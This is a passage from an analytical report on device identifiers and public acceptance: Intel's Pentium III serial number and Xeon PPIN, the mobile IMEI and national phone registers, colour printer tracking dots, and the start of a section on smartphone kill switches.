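Press attention probably threatened Intel more than the number of complaints did. The dispute reached the top of the New York Times front page, according to IT World Canada, just as Intel was preparing to spend more than $300 million advertising the Pentium III. This fits King's finding that media attention is important to boycotts.

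Campaigners recommended an alternative chip without a serial number, the K6-III from Intel's main rival, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), according to WSWS's *Privacy rights threatened by Intel's new computer chip* (1999). But AMD did not promise to keep serial numbers out of its chips. It said in a statement that it understood the reasons for Intel's feature but was concerned about privacy and was "evaluating the alternatives", as quoted in The Register's *AMD appears to waver over chip security ID* (1999).

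Intel was also far larger, making about 85 per cent of the world's computer processors. In a separate competition case settled in 1999, the FTC had alleged that Intel held monopoly power in general-purpose microprocessors. "Available at a real cost" is therefore a fair entry for buyer alternatives, although a home buyer could switch more easily than a company that had standardised on Intel. Buyers could also choose a Pentium III computer with the serial number switched off in the BIOS, which may have given them less reason to leave Intel.

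It is unclear whether the boycott reduced Intel's sales. Intel's share price rose slightly on the day the boycott began, so investors did not seem worried, but one day's price is weak evidence about what buyers did later.

### Why Intel dropped the number

The most direct account of the decision to drop the serial number is McCullagh (2000), *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*, published by Wired on 27 April 2000. Willamette was the development name of Intel's next processor. An unnamed Intel source told McCullagh that a management committee had made the decision after hearing from marketing, privacy and engineering staff who opposed the number, and that the security gains were "not sufficient to overcome the bad rep".

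Intel blamed a lack of interest from security firms rather than pressure from privacy groups, though a spokesman conceded to The Register that there was "an element of negativity" around the number. Intel also said that newer technologies were better suited to the job, and an insider cited digital certificates and smartcards. The Register pointed out that both had existed before the serial number. McCullagh's source said that Willamette would also lack support for hardware digital certificates, which banks wanted. It is therefore hard to believe that Intel dropped the number only because it had a better replacement ready.

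Software firms showed little interest in the serial number. Microsoft told The Register that it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had. Some corporate managers may have used it to track their computers, but that did not require letting every website request it.

Part of the reason was that the number offered little security. In *Intel's Processor ID*, the cryptographer Schneier (1999) compared it to an identity card that shopkeepers may not look at. They can ask for the number on it but have to accept whatever answer they get. Similarly, a website could not tell whether a number came from the chip or from software that had intercepted the request and supplied a false one. Schneier concluded that he could not build a secure system for identification, copy protection or online shopping on such a number. He compared the serial number to Clipper because wrongdoers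 would get round the system and everyone else would lose privacy.

He thought the number had one good use, tracking stolen processors, which Intel had said it would not do. Thieves hijacked lorries carrying Pentium II chips and sometimes killed the drivers. Buyers could have checked a chip against a database of stolen processors' serial numbers before paying for it.

The Cambridge computer scientist Markus Kuhn doubted that the number changed much for privacy either. In *Intel announcements at RSA '99*, an e-mail sent two days after the announcement, Kuhn (1999) pointed out that many computers already had serial numbers in their BIOS and other parts, which a simple program could combine into an identifier much like Intel's. If he was right, the opponents were overstating what was new about the number. But the older numbers were a by-product of how computers were built, whereas Intel was encouraging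 websites to identify people by its number.

The competing explanations are linked. A feature with weak security attracts few software firms, and the boycott probably made this one even less attractive. Once the big computer makers switched the number off on home models, an online shop could not rely on its customers having it enabled. Disabling the number by default therefore helped cause the lack of interest that Intel later gave as its reason.

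The evidence suggests that bad publicity mattered and that Intel had little to lose by giving in. McCullagh's source supports this by weighing a small gain against damage to Intel's reputation, but that is one anonymous source. Nothing published shows how the committee would have decided if banks and software firms had been using the number heavily. Nextgov reported that Intel kept the number in the Pentium III itself, so this was a withdrawal from the next product generation rather than a recall.

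### The number in Intel's server processors

Intel brought back a readable serial number in its Xeon server processors around 2013. *x86/mce* (Luck, 2016), a change to the Linux operating system by an Intel engineer, describes it as a factory-set number in Xeons from the Ivy Bridge generation onwards. The number is called the Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN) and is mainly used to find faulty chips.

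A large data centre may have thousands of servers, many with several processors each. When a processor detects a hardware error, Linux can include the PPIN in the error record so staff know which chip to replace. Intel can also use the number to identify the chip's factory and production run, which helps it trace defects.

Software reads the PPIN in a different way from the Pentium III number. It is in a special register that only the operating system can read, and a second register controls access. Two bits in the control register matter, as the code in Luck (2022), in *PPIN (Protected Processor Inventory Number) updates*, makes clear:

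| Enable bit | Lock bit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The number is off, but the operating system can turn it on |
| 0 | 1 | The number is off, and the operating system cannot turn it on |
| 1 | Either | The operating system can read the number |

If Linux finds the PPIN off but unlocked, it tries to turn it on. An owner who does not want Linux to read the PPIN can lock it off in the BIOS if the server has that option. Some desktop and laptop chips may also contain a PPIN for the computer maker's stock control, but Luck writes that the BIOS in finished products leaves it locked off. In March 1999, by contrast, Linux developers were discussing code to switch off the Pentium III's serial number whenever the computer started, according to a message from Cazabon.

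Use of the number has gradually widened. The developers of Xen, software that runs several virtual computers on one machine, adopted Luck's error-record change in *x86* (2019) and noted that newer AMD processors had a similar number. In 2022 Luck proposed letting administrators look up the PPIN at any time, because an inventory number that appeared only after an error was "user hostile". Phoronix's *Convenient Intel PPIN Reporting To Come With Linux 5.18* reported that the next version of Linux would include the change. Lenovo Press has since published a guide to setting up and reading the number on Lenovo servers.

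Luck acknowledged that a unique identifier raised "several privacy concerns", but noted that the number was enabled only on server chips, that the BIOS might be able to lock it, and that only an administrator could read the new file. The first Linux maintainer to reply asked him to change the label in the subject line.

The PPIN seems never to have attracted a boycott or a complaint to regulators. Few members of the public have heard of it, but many server administrators have, and some can lock it off, so their lack of protest is better evidence of acceptance than the public's. On the scale used here, it is "kept and used".

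| | Pentium III serial number | Xeon PPIN |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Announced before launch, with heavy press coverage | Published in technical documents that few people outside the industry read |
| Who could read it | Any program on the computer, and websites through such a program | The server's administrator and operating system |
| Choice | Planned as opt-out, then opt-in through the utility; actual default depended on the computer maker | Depends on the server's settings; locked off on finished desktops and laptops |
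| Stated purpose | Secure online transactions and tracking company computers | Finding faulty processors and keeping an inventory |
| Buyer alternatives | AMD's K6-III, from a much smaller maker | Newer AMD processors have a similar number |
| Outcome | Withdrawn from the next generation, 2000 | Kept and used, as of 2024 |

Both numbers came from Intel and each identified a single processor, so the two cases show that buyers don't always reject a readable serial number in a processor. They are less useful for choosing among the five explanations, because they differ in publicity, access, purpose and customers. A home computer's number could identify the person using it, while a server's number usually identifies company equipment. The server buyers also wanted to track their machines, a use that Intel had offered in 1999 along with another that hardly anyone adopted.

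## The IMEI number in mobile phones

Every mobile phone has an International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI), a 15-digit number that lets a network recognise the handset whichever SIM card is in it. Like Intel's serial number, it is meant to be permanent, but for years anyone with a computer and a cable could change it. Phone makers have still used it since the arrival of GSM, the digital standard that spread from Europe in the 1990s, and several governments have made altering it a crime.

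### The 15 digits

The first eight digits of an IMEI are a code for the model and the next six are a serial number for the individual phone, according to iTecSpec's *Representation of IMEI*, a copy of part of the current standard. In the number 490154203237518, for example, the model code is 49015420 and the serial number is 323751. Six digits allow a million serial numbers, so a maker that sells more than a million phones of one model needs another model code.

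The last digit, 8, is a check digit, which anyone can calculate from the other 14. The method is to double every second digit, add up all the digits that result (so 18 counts as 1 + 8), and find what must be added to reach a multiple of ten:

| Step | | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 14 digits | 4 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
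| Every second digit doubled | 4 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Amount added to the total | 4 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The total is 52, and 60 − 52 = 8, so the number is valid. If an owner reporting a theft misread the 7 as a 1, the total would be 49 and the check digit would have to be 1 instead of 8, so the operator's staff would notice the mistake. The check digit does not prevent forgery, because a forger can calculate it too.

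### How a network uses the number

A phone gives the network two identifiers. The SIM card, which the operator issues, contains a number that identifies the subscriber for billing, and subscribers keep this number when they move the card to a new phone. The IMEI identifies the handset, so it stays the same if a thief puts another SIM card into a stolen phone.

Operators can keep a database called an equipment identity register, with up to three lists. ETSI's *International Mobile station Equipment Identities (IMEI)* (2000), from the European body that maintained the GSM standard, defines them as follows:

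| List | What it contains | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| White | Ranges of numbers that may use the network | Refuses any phone that is not on the list |
| Black | Individual phones to be barred | Refuses them |
| Grey | Phones of interest to the operator | Connects them but tracks them, "for evaluation or other purposes" |

The network can request the IMEI whenever the phone tries to connect, and again during a call. If the register shows that the phone is barred or unknown, the network must cut it off, except for emergency calls.

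A white list gives its keeper much more power than a black list, because it affects every phone that nobody has approved rather than only those that someone has reported. GSM provided for both, so governments that later tied the IMEI to import duty did not need makers to add anything to the phone.

Each operator decides whether to use the lists. Those that do can share their black lists daily through a central database, so that a phone barred by one network will not work on another, according to GSMA's *IMEI Database Overview* (2012). But many operators were slow to join. Rob Conway, chief executive of the GSMA trade association, blamed the "prohibitively high" cost per subscriber of running a local register, according to RCR Wireless' *GSMA updates database to track stolen phones*.

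The system also relies on phones to report their true numbers, a weakness similar to the one Schneier had criticised in Intel's serial number. In a paper for a standards meeting, ETSI (1999) warned that registers would be impossible to run effectively unless makers protected the IMEI better.

### Why few people objected

Evidence of early opposition to the IMEI is hard to find. In June 1995 the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (1995), which briefs British MPs, reviewed the growth of mobile phone crime. It saw a strong case for keeping better track of phones' identifying numbers, and the main argument it recorded against tighter regulation was that regulation might reduce competition. It did not mention anyone who wanted phones without a number. A briefing about crime might have overlooked privacy campaigners, but it at least shows that the pressure on politicians was for more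 tracking.

Buyers could not choose a phone without an identifier. The GSM standard required every maker to include the IMEI, and older analogue phones had their own electronic serial number. An analogue phone transmitted this number and its telephone number about every 30 seconds while switched on, and anyone with a £1,000 radio scanner could pick them up. GSM phones encrypted their signals, so a privacy-conscious buyer in 1995 had good reason to prefer one.

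The IMEI also gave operators little new information. They already had to know which subscriber was calling to send a bill, and roughly where the phone was to connect a call. The IMEI mainly added a way to tell when someone used several SIM cards in the same phone. That matters to a person trying to stay anonymous, but most customers had only one SIM card.

Protection against theft only partly explains why the IMEI was accepted. It was part of the IMEI's stated purpose from the start, along with barring faulty equipment, but many owners waited years for it. In Britain, One2One, Orange and Virgin could cut off stolen handsets, but Vodafone and BT Cellnet refused to install the technology. Tech Monitor reported that the two companies said it was not cost-effective and that customers were not asking for it. Both had run GSM networks since 1994 but were still only preparing to bar stolen phones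 in the summer of 2002. For about eight years their customers carried an identifier that gave them little protection, and there is no sign that they protested.

The IMEI's acceptance suggests that a feature can become routine before it benefits owners if they cannot avoid it and hardly notice it. It is weak evidence that owners approved of the number. The IMEI was never secret, since makers print it on the phone or its packaging, but few buyers would have known what a network could do with it.

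### Britain makes it a crime to change the number

Changing a phone's identifier, known as re-chipping, was legal in Britain in the 1990s. According to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, it began as a way to reconnect second-hand phones or replace faulty ones without going through the companies that sold airtime. Thieves then used the same equipment. The United States outlawed unauthorised re-chipping in 1994, but the British government was not yet convinced that a new law would help.

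By 2002 it had changed its mind. Mobile phones were stolen in 28 per cent of robberies in 2000–01, up from 8 per cent three years earlier. Ministers told Parliament that BT Cellnet estimated up to 1.5 million phones on its network might have altered IMEI numbers (Hansard, 2002). One number appeared on more than 9,000 phones. A kit for changing the IMEI cost less than £150, and some market stalls openly offered the service.

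Some of the theft figures were doubtful. Dominic Grieve, a Conservative MP, pointed out that people had reported 8,210 more Nokia phones stolen than Nokia had ever made, which suggested insurance fraud. The number of altered phones was also an estimate. The police and the industry had tracked 300 stolen phones and found only 10 per cent in use under their original IMEI numbers, but some of the others could have gone abroad or been thrown away.

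The Mobile Telephones (Re-programming) Act 2002 made it an offence to change an IMEI or interfere with its operation, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Having or supplying equipment for this also became an offence if the person intended, or knew of, its unlawful use. The manufacturer and anyone with its written permission are exempt, but the phone's owner has no automatic exemption. The government restricted changes in this way because it saw "no legitimate reason" for anyone but the maker or its agents to alter the number, according to the Home Office's explanatory notes, *Mobile Telephones (Re-programming) Act 2002* (2002).

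All three main parties supported the bill. In the House of Lords' opening debate, also in Hansard (2002), peers questioned the length of the sentences and whether an offence of supplying equipment might apply to ordinary computer shops, but none of them raised privacy. In the Commons, the Liberal Democrat Norman Baker mentioned tracking, but his point was that organised criminals might want to escape it by changing their phones' IMEI numbers.

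The law met some objection outside Parliament. In *Hack Your Phone, Go to Jail*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, thodu (2002) accepted that the law had a good purpose but worried about the blurred line between legitimate modifications and illegal hacking, and asked whether a ban on modifying computers would come next. The post drew several hundred comments. The objection concerned an owner's freedom to change a device, which later became central to the dispute over printers and tractors.

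The GSM standard required phone models approved after 1 June 2002 to resist any change to the IMEI after manufacture. In November 2002, the five British networks launched a shared register of blocked phones. According to a presentation published by the European Commission, the register held about 647,000 phones by May 2003, but a phone blocked in Britain would still work abroad. The figure reflects how widely operators used the register, but not whether it reduced theft.

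Other countries passed similar laws. Section 80 of Ghana's *Electronic Communications Act, 2008* (ICT Policy Africa, 2008) defines the offence in almost the same words as the British Act. In India, tampering with an IMEI can lead to three years in prison, according to IANS's *IMEI tampering punishable by up to three years jail time* (2026).

Intel had dropped its easily faked serial number, but governments and phone makers tried to make the IMEI reliable. They had much more reason to, because every operator already depended on a common standard and stolen phones had become a political problem.

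### From stolen phones to import duty and policing

Pakistan uses the IMEI to collect tax. Its telecommunications regulator introduced the Device Identification Registration and Blocking System (DIRBS) at the end of 2018. Someone who brings a phone into the country can use it on a local network for 60 days. The networks then block it unless the owner has registered the IMEI and paid any duty. In practice this is a white list, since a phone that is neither stolen nor faulty can be blocked because its owner has not paid.

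Some national phone registers store the owner's telephone number and passport or identity card details alongside the IMEI. The IMEI, which originally identified a handset, then also identifies its owner, even if they change their SIM card.

India's central register is more closely tied to policing. Owners report a lost or stolen phone through Sanchar Saathi, a government service that opened as a website in 2023, and all Indian networks then block the phone. According to ETV Bharat's *Sanchar Saathi Helps Recover Over 77,000 Stolen Handsets In July* (2026), if someone puts a SIM card into the phone, the network alerts the owner and the police, and the police receive details of that SIM card. The system therefore helps to find whoever has the phone, whereas a simple blacklist only makes the phone less useful to that person.

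The Indian government also blocks phones without the owner's request. By December 2025 it had blocked 621,000 IMEIs linked to fraud, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office. The government had also set up a system called Device Setu for registering phones and keeping out counterfeits.

None of these uses required a new identifier. A buyer who accepted the IMEI in the 1990s as a defence against theft would have had little reason to expect its use in a tax system or a police alert. The purpose a maker or government announces at launch is therefore a poor guide to how others will later use a permanent number.

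### Android 10 closes the number to ordinary apps

Networks could read the IMEI, and on earlier versions of Android, Google's phone software, so could any app that had the owner's permission to see the phone's status. Advertisers and app makers valued the number because it stayed the same even after an owner deleted an app or erased the phone. It therefore raised the same privacy problem as Intel's serial number.

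Android 10, released in 2019, restricted the IMEI to software with a special permission that ordinary apps cannot obtain. Phone makers and mobile operators can still give their own apps access, and an employer that fully manages a company phone can read its IMEI. Other apps have to use more limited identifiers, such as an advertising number that the owner can reset. Mobile networks still receive the IMEI when a phone connects.

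Networks still use the IMEI routinely, but ordinary apps can no longer read it. The difference is reasonable, because a network needs the number to run a service the owner has chosen and already knows who the subscriber is, whereas a game or a torch app rarely needs a permanent identifier. Similarly, only the Intel number with restricted access lasted.

However, the Android change is evidence of Google's judgement more than of what owners would accept, because Google made the decision for everyone. An owner can no longer allow an ordinary app to read the IMEI, but can still dial *#06# to see the number and type it in.

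### India's order to preinstall Sanchar Saathi

In January 2025 India launched the Sanchar Saathi app, which let people block stolen phones, check whether an IMEI was genuine and report suspicious calls. On 28 November the telecommunications ministry ordered phone makers to install it on all new phones within 90 days, and to add it through a software update to phones already on their way to shops. The ministry sent the order privately to selected companies, and Reuters obtained a copy, according to TRT World's *India wants its non-deletable cyber safety app on every new phone*.

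The ministry's stated reason was that duplicate or fake IMEIs cause "serious endangerment" of telecoms security. Criminals can disguise a stolen phone by giving it a genuine phone's IMEI, and the genuine phone's owner may come under suspicion. An app that checks the IMEI could help people avoid buying such a phone second-hand. It is less clear why every phone had to have the app, since buyers could already make the same check on the website.

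The order went beyond the existing register because it put government software on the phone. Indian rules allow the government to give directions to makers of any equipment with an IMEI. But the lawyer Ananya K (2026) points out in *Between Fraud Prevention And Digital Autonomy* that the government had until then mostly placed security duties on network operators. A network can block a phone without seeing what is stored on it, whereas owners had to trust that a permanent app would not be used to look at their data.

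Opposition politicians and members of the public objected that the app could invade privacy and enable surveillance. Mishi Choudhary, a digital rights lawyer, argued that the order took away users' choice. According to Maruccia's *India orders mandatory security app on phones, Apple refuses to comply (Update)*, Apple reportedly refused to comply, and Samsung was also said to have resisted in private. Apple had only about 4.5 per cent of India's 735 million smartphones, but that is still some 33 million phones.

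The government's account of the order then became confused. The order required makers to ensure that users could not disable or restrict the app's functions. India Today NE's *Sanchar Saathi App can be deleted, says Union Minister Jyotiraditya Scindia* reported that the communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, said on 2 December that users could delete the app and that it would stay inactive unless they registered. The Wire reported that he later said people had "misconstrued" the relevant paragraph. The ministry may have meant only to stop makers from disabling or restricting the app themselves, but owners had little reason to read the wording that way.

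On 3 December, five days after issuing the order, the government withdrew it. The Ministry of Communications' *Government removes mandatory pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi App* (2025) reported 14 million downloads and said that the app's growing acceptance had made compulsory installation unnecessary. It did not mention the criticism. Bloomberg Government's *India Scraps Phone Security App Order After Public Backlash* (2025) attributed the reversal to concerns about privacy and surveillance. This explanation fits the timing much better, because the app had not suddenly become popular in the five days after the order.

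The register and the compulsory app make a useful pair, because the same government promoted both for much the same purpose:

| | India's IMEI register | Compulsory Sanchar Saathi app |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Public service with its own website | Private order, which the press revealed |
| Who holds control | Networks and government; owners can ask for a block | Government and phone makers, under the order as written |
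| Choice | No phone can join a network without an IMEI | No refusal in the order; the minister said users could delete the app |
| Stated purpose | Recovering stolen phones and preventing fraud | Preventing fraud with fake IMEIs and helping to recover phones |
| Buyer alternatives | None | None among the major brands, if all had complied |
| Outcome | Kept and used, as of November 2026 | Order withdrawn in December 2025 |

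Third-party control and a lack of alternatives cannot explain the different outcomes, because both features had them. The secrecy of the order probably made people more suspicious, and so did the idea of permanent government software on a device that holds their messages and photographs. Comparing the two features does not separate these causes, but it does show that phone makers can resist a feature even when buyers have no alternative.

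Sanchar Saathi kept growing as a voluntary service. The number of phones traced rose from 2.6 million in December 2025 to 3.8 million in October 2026, and the number recovered roughly doubled to more than 1.4 million. ETV Bharat's *Sanchar Saathi Portal Crosses 30 Crore Visits* (2026) reported that Indian networks had by then blocked 6.1 million lost or stolen phones. Owners had therefore got back about 23 per cent of them. These are the government's own figures, and they do not show how many phones the police would have found without the service. IANS's *Sanchar Saathi helped recover over 14 lakh lost phones* (2026; a lakh is 100,000) reported that the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was still promoting the service in late November 2026.

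## Tracking dots in colour laser printers

Most colour laser printers and copiers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page. The pattern contains the machine's serial number, and often the date and time of printing, so anyone who can decode it can tell which printer produced an anonymous page. Makers developed such codes in the 1980s and 1990s to help governments trace forged banknotes. Few printer makers told buyers about the dots, whereas phone makers print the IMEI on the phone or its packaging. Printer makers kept using the dots after journalists and campaigners exposed the practice.

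IT World Canada reported that the dots cover less than a thousandth of the page. They are also yellow, which hardly shows on white paper. They look black under blue light, so an owner can usually find them with a blue torch and a magnifying glass.

### Reading a DocuColor page

In October 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the civil liberties group that had campaigned against Clipper, announced that it had decoded the dots from Xerox's DocuColor family of printers. It had collected sample pages from volunteers for months. Cheung's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots* reports that the team photographed the dots with a $60 children's microscope and spent less than $1,000 in all.

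EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of 15 columns and eight rows. The printer repeats the grid over the whole page, so a fragment can be enough to identify the machine. The top position in each column is a parity bit, used to detect errors, and the seven below it stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The column's value is the sum of the numbers marked with a dot.

Before it had cracked the code, EFF published a pattern from a DocuColor 12 in a San Francisco copy shop and wondered whether the printer had encrypted it. It had not. EFF's *DocuColor pattern interpretation* (2005), a program for reading the dots, assigns a meaning to each column, and the copy shop's pattern can be read as follows:

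| Column | Positions with a dot | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32, 16, 2 | 50 | Minute |
| 5 | 8, 4 | 12 | Hour |
| 6 | 16, 4, 1 | 21 | Day |
| 7 | 4, 2 | 6 | Month (June) |
| 8 | 4, 1 | 5 | Year (2005) |
| 14 | 16, 4, 1 | 21 | Serial number, first two digits |
| 13 | 4, 1 | 05 | Serial number, next two digits |
| 12 | 16, 8, 4 | 28 | Serial number, next two digits |
| 11 | 32, 16, 8, 1 | 57 | Serial number, last two digits |

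Printer 21052857 therefore produced the page at 12:50 on 21 June 2005, if its clock was right. Some models have six-digit serial numbers and do not use column 14. If this printer was one of them, its number would be 052857.

The parity bits help people read a smudged or badly photographed page. The printer adds a dot at the top of a column if the column would otherwise contain an even number of dots. Column 6 has three, so its top position is empty, while column 7 has two and gets a third. The printer uses the first column in the same way for the rows below the top one.

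If someone reading the copy shop's page missed the dot worth 4 in column 6, they would count two dots in that column and eight instead of nine in the row worth 4. Both counts should be odd, so the missing dot must be where the column and row cross. Like the check digit in an IMEI, parity can be used to detect mistakes but not forgeries.

EFF could not read Canon's dots, which were not arranged in a rectangle. The most thorough later survey is *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (2018), by Timo Richter and colleagues at the Technical University of Dresden. They examined patterns from 106 printer models by 18 makers and found four coding schemes. Some makers probably shared designs or parts, since so many of them used so few schemes.

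### Makers, central banks and the police

Xerox developed its first code in about 1984. Its senior researcher Peter Crean told PC World that several countries had been reluctant to let the company sell colour copiers because people might use them to forge money. A Xerox anti-counterfeiting expert gave a similar explanation to Lauren Weinstein, who ran an e-mail newsletter on privacy. *IDs in Color Copies* (Weinstein, 1999) reported that makers in Japan, where colour copiers first appeared, had hoped to avoid laws restricting the machines. In an early attempt, one American maker etched a serial number on the underside of the copier's glass.

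By 2005 Xerox was describing its role differently. A spokesman said it was helping an agency that had asked, and EFF wrote that makers had developed the codes at the request of the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting. These accounts may describe different stages, since makers could have begun the practice to reassure governments, which then wanted the whole industry to adopt it.

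*Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based mostly on American and European government documents, describes the later system. In the early 1990s, a group of European central banks negotiated with the Japanese makers' trade association, which proposed a "voluntary arrangement". From about 1993, each maker added codes to its machines' output and sent the association a list of the codes every year.

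The association supplied the authorities with a program called BITMAP. An investigator scanned a suspect banknote, and the program identified the maker of the machine that had printed it. The maker then identified the individual machine free of charge. By 1998, about 23 countries were receiving the program, but the central banks had been collecting complaints about makers that were slow to help.

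No American law required the codes, but according to Weinstein, makers had the "clear impression" that Congress would quickly require them if they left the codes out. The arrangement was voluntary in roughly the way Clipper was, except that almost every maker joined.

Weinstein also reported that the Secret Service had seen a fall of about 30 per cent in attempts to counterfeit money on colour copiers. It is impossible to say how much of this was due to the codes, because the figure came from an agency that supported them and makers had introduced other defences too, such as copiers that applied extra blue toner to anything resembling a banknote. The fall also came after word of these measures had spread in the industry. Even secret codes could help to catch forgers, but forgers had to know about the codes to be deterred by them.

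Central banks had a separate system that stopped people from scanning and printing banknotes. Adobe quietly added it to Photoshop, according to Fox News' *secret tracking codes found in laser printers*. That system is a control feature, whereas the dots are only an identifier.

Police soon used the dots to investigate more than forged banknotes. In 2004 Dutch railway police used a printer code to investigate forged train tickets. *Tracking counterfeits through laser printers* (Canton, 2008) reports that they visited a distributor whose records showed only which batch the printer had come in, and left with sales details for the whole batch of about 100 machines. *Tracking dots in printers* notes that by 2007 Europol, the European Union's police agency, was handling more requests about other documents than about forged euros.

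### Exposure in 1999 and again in 2004

Weinstein published Xerox's confirmation of the dots in December 1999, although many accounts say the public first learned of them in 2004. He noted that the Wall Street Journal had already covered the subject. His source told him that Xerox decoded pages a couple of times a week for American requests, and that some government agencies no longer needed a court order.

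Weinstein's report attracted interest at first, drawing 413 comments on the technology forum Slashdot in a discussion titled *IDs in Color Copies*. The trade publication Route Fifty (2000) ran a column about the codes in March 2000. No organised campaign seems to have followed, even though Intel was about to drop an identifier it had disclosed, after a year of protests.

In November 2004 PC World brought the story to a wider audience. This time Crean spoke under his own name and compared the code to a car's number plate, calling it "a trail back to you". He said a chip close to the laser added the dots, and PC World warned that owners who tried to disable it would probably break the printer. John Morris, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said makers should at least notify buyers. The Secret Service's promise to use the codes only in criminal cases did not reassure him,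 because no statute backed it.

This second report also had little immediate effect. The following October, after EFF had cracked the DocuColor code, a newspaper columnist admitted in *Privacy worries?* that "most of us ignored the news".

The discovery that the dots recorded the time of printing forced the authorities to respond. A Secret Service spokesman told the Washington Post that the code was "strictly a countermeasure" against counterfeiting (Musgrove, 2005, *Sleuths Crack Tracking Code Discovered in Color Printers*). Hewlett-Packard said it supported cooperation between printer makers and those fighting counterfeiters. Neither offered to limit the dots or let owners turn them off.

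### Records requests, a campaign and a question in Brussels

EFF first asked the Secret Service for records in 2005 and eventually sent requests to ten federal agencies. In December 2008 the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints American banknotes, released documents to EFF, including an e-mail in which officials shared Canton's newspaper column about European privacy concerns. The officials therefore knew of the criticism, but the e-mail does not show what they thought of it.

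In 2007 Benjamin Mako Hill and other members of a research group at the MIT Media Lab started Seeing Yellow, a campaign that encouraged owners to ask their printer's maker to switch off the dots. The group called the use of the dots a "direct attack" on owners' privacy and their right to anonymous speech, according to Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers. EFF directed its supporters to the campaign. There is no sign that any maker agreed, or that many owners took part.

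Satu Hassi, a Finnish Green member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission whether the makers' practices, including what they told buyers, were lawful. The justice commissioner replied in January 2008 in *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission* (Frattini, 2008). He wrote that he knew of no specific European or national law on the subject. He thought the codes did not necessarily reveal personal data, but that using them to identify individuals might violate the right to privacy.

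Some headlines made this sound like a finding against the makers. The Register (2008) explained more accurately that Frattini had not said the dots broke any law, because Hassi's question included no evidence that anyone was using them to identify individuals. The Dutch ticket case would have been relevant, since the police had obtained sales details for about a hundred printers to find one. Frattini listed the existing privacy laws in his reply but promised neither an investigation nor new rules.

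### The Reality Winner case

In June 2017 the news site The Intercept published a scan of a secret NSA report, and the FBI arrested Reality Winner, a contractor, for leaking it. The scan contained yellow dots from a Xerox DocuColor. Rob Graham, a security researcher, used EFF's tool to decode the print date and the printer's serial number. The dots became more widely known, and IBTimes UK wrote that they could lead the authorities "straight back to" Winner.

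EFF was more cautious, writing that the dots "could have played a role". The FBI's affidavit supporting Winner's arrest did not mention them. According to the affidavit, the scan showed creases, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out of the building. The NSA's computer records showed that six people had printed it, and one of them, Winner, had e-mailed The Intercept from her work computer.

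Investigators might have read the dots and left them out of the affidavit, but they did not need the dots because the NSA already kept a log of who printed what. Without that log, the dots would have mattered more, but they would have identified only a machine that several people may have shared. The case proves that the dots can survive in a published scan, but not that investigators used them to identify the leaker.

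### Why exposure did not end the practice

The typical owner is not noticeably affected by the dots, which do not slow the printer or spoil the page. A person who never prints anything sensitive has no reason to fear them. EFF's Seth Schoen compared them to a Soviet programme that collected typewriter samples to trace underground literature. That is a serious objection for dissidents and whistleblowers, but people who need anonymity are poorly placed to lead a public campaign.

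Buyers who did object had no reliable alternative. EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* recorded no visible dots on any of the 14 Oki and four Samsung models tested. But EFF warned that a printer without visible dots might mark its pages in some other way. In 2017 it added that all recent colour laser printers probably used some kind of tracking code. It also invited makers to state publicly that their machines did not use one, but its web page includes no such statement.

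Buyers could avoid tracking dots by giving up colour laser printing. Xerox said in 1999 that its machines did not mark black-and-white copies, and EFF knew of no inkjet printers that deliberately encoded their serial numbers. The fair entry for buyer alternatives is therefore "available at a real cost" for a buyer who could manage with black-and-white or inkjet printing, and "none" for an office that needed colour laser prints.

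It is less certain that no maker could have dropped the codes alone. A firm that did so risked annoying the Secret Service and the central banks, and perhaps prompting a law, to gain a few privacy-conscious customers. But no law prevented it. Schneier on Security's *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* noted in 2014 that makers were free to stop or to let customers opt out. If the Oki and Samsung machines had no hidden codes, some makers had sold printers without them, at least for a time. In that case, a lack of demand for such printers may be as important as government pressure in explaining why other makers kept the codes.

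The stated purpose also made the dots hard to oppose. Few people defend counterfeiting, and many critics wanted notice to buyers and legal limits rather than an end to the codes. In a 2005 paper, EFF said that informed buyers might reasonably choose a printer with dots. Intel's critics, by contrast, had demanded that the company disable its number. The wider police use described above was a stronger argument against the dots, but it was hard to find in Europol's reports.

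Timing probably helped the printer makers too. Intel announced its number before the chip went on sale, so opponents had a single company to press and a launch to disrupt. By the time EFF decoded the dots, nearly every large printer maker used them, and Schoen had already found them on pages from printers at least ten years old. Because the dots had gone unpublicised for so long, most critics learned of them too late to stop a launch. They also could not be sure that printers without visible dots left their pages unmarked.

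On the scale used here, the dots are "kept and used". The best evidence about the printers themselves dates from 2017 and 2018. EFF no longer updates its list, and nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of the printers now on sale. The rating still stands in 2026 because no maker appears to have announced since 2018 that it has stopped using tracking codes, and the campaigns of the 2000s have not resumed.

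## Smartphone kill switches

In 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, an anti-theft feature that can make an iPhone useless to anyone who steals it. California soon required something similar on new smartphones, and London's police have since complained that thieves can get round the lock. Activation Lock is more powerful than the tracking dots that printers add to pages, but Apple explains it to customers and lets them turn it off, while printer owners cannot switch off the dots and many have never heard of them.

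Politicians and journalists often call features like Activation Lock kill switches. Strictly speaking, a kill switch disables a device by remote command, whereas Activation Lock works automatically when someone tries to set up the phone again.

### How Activation Lock works

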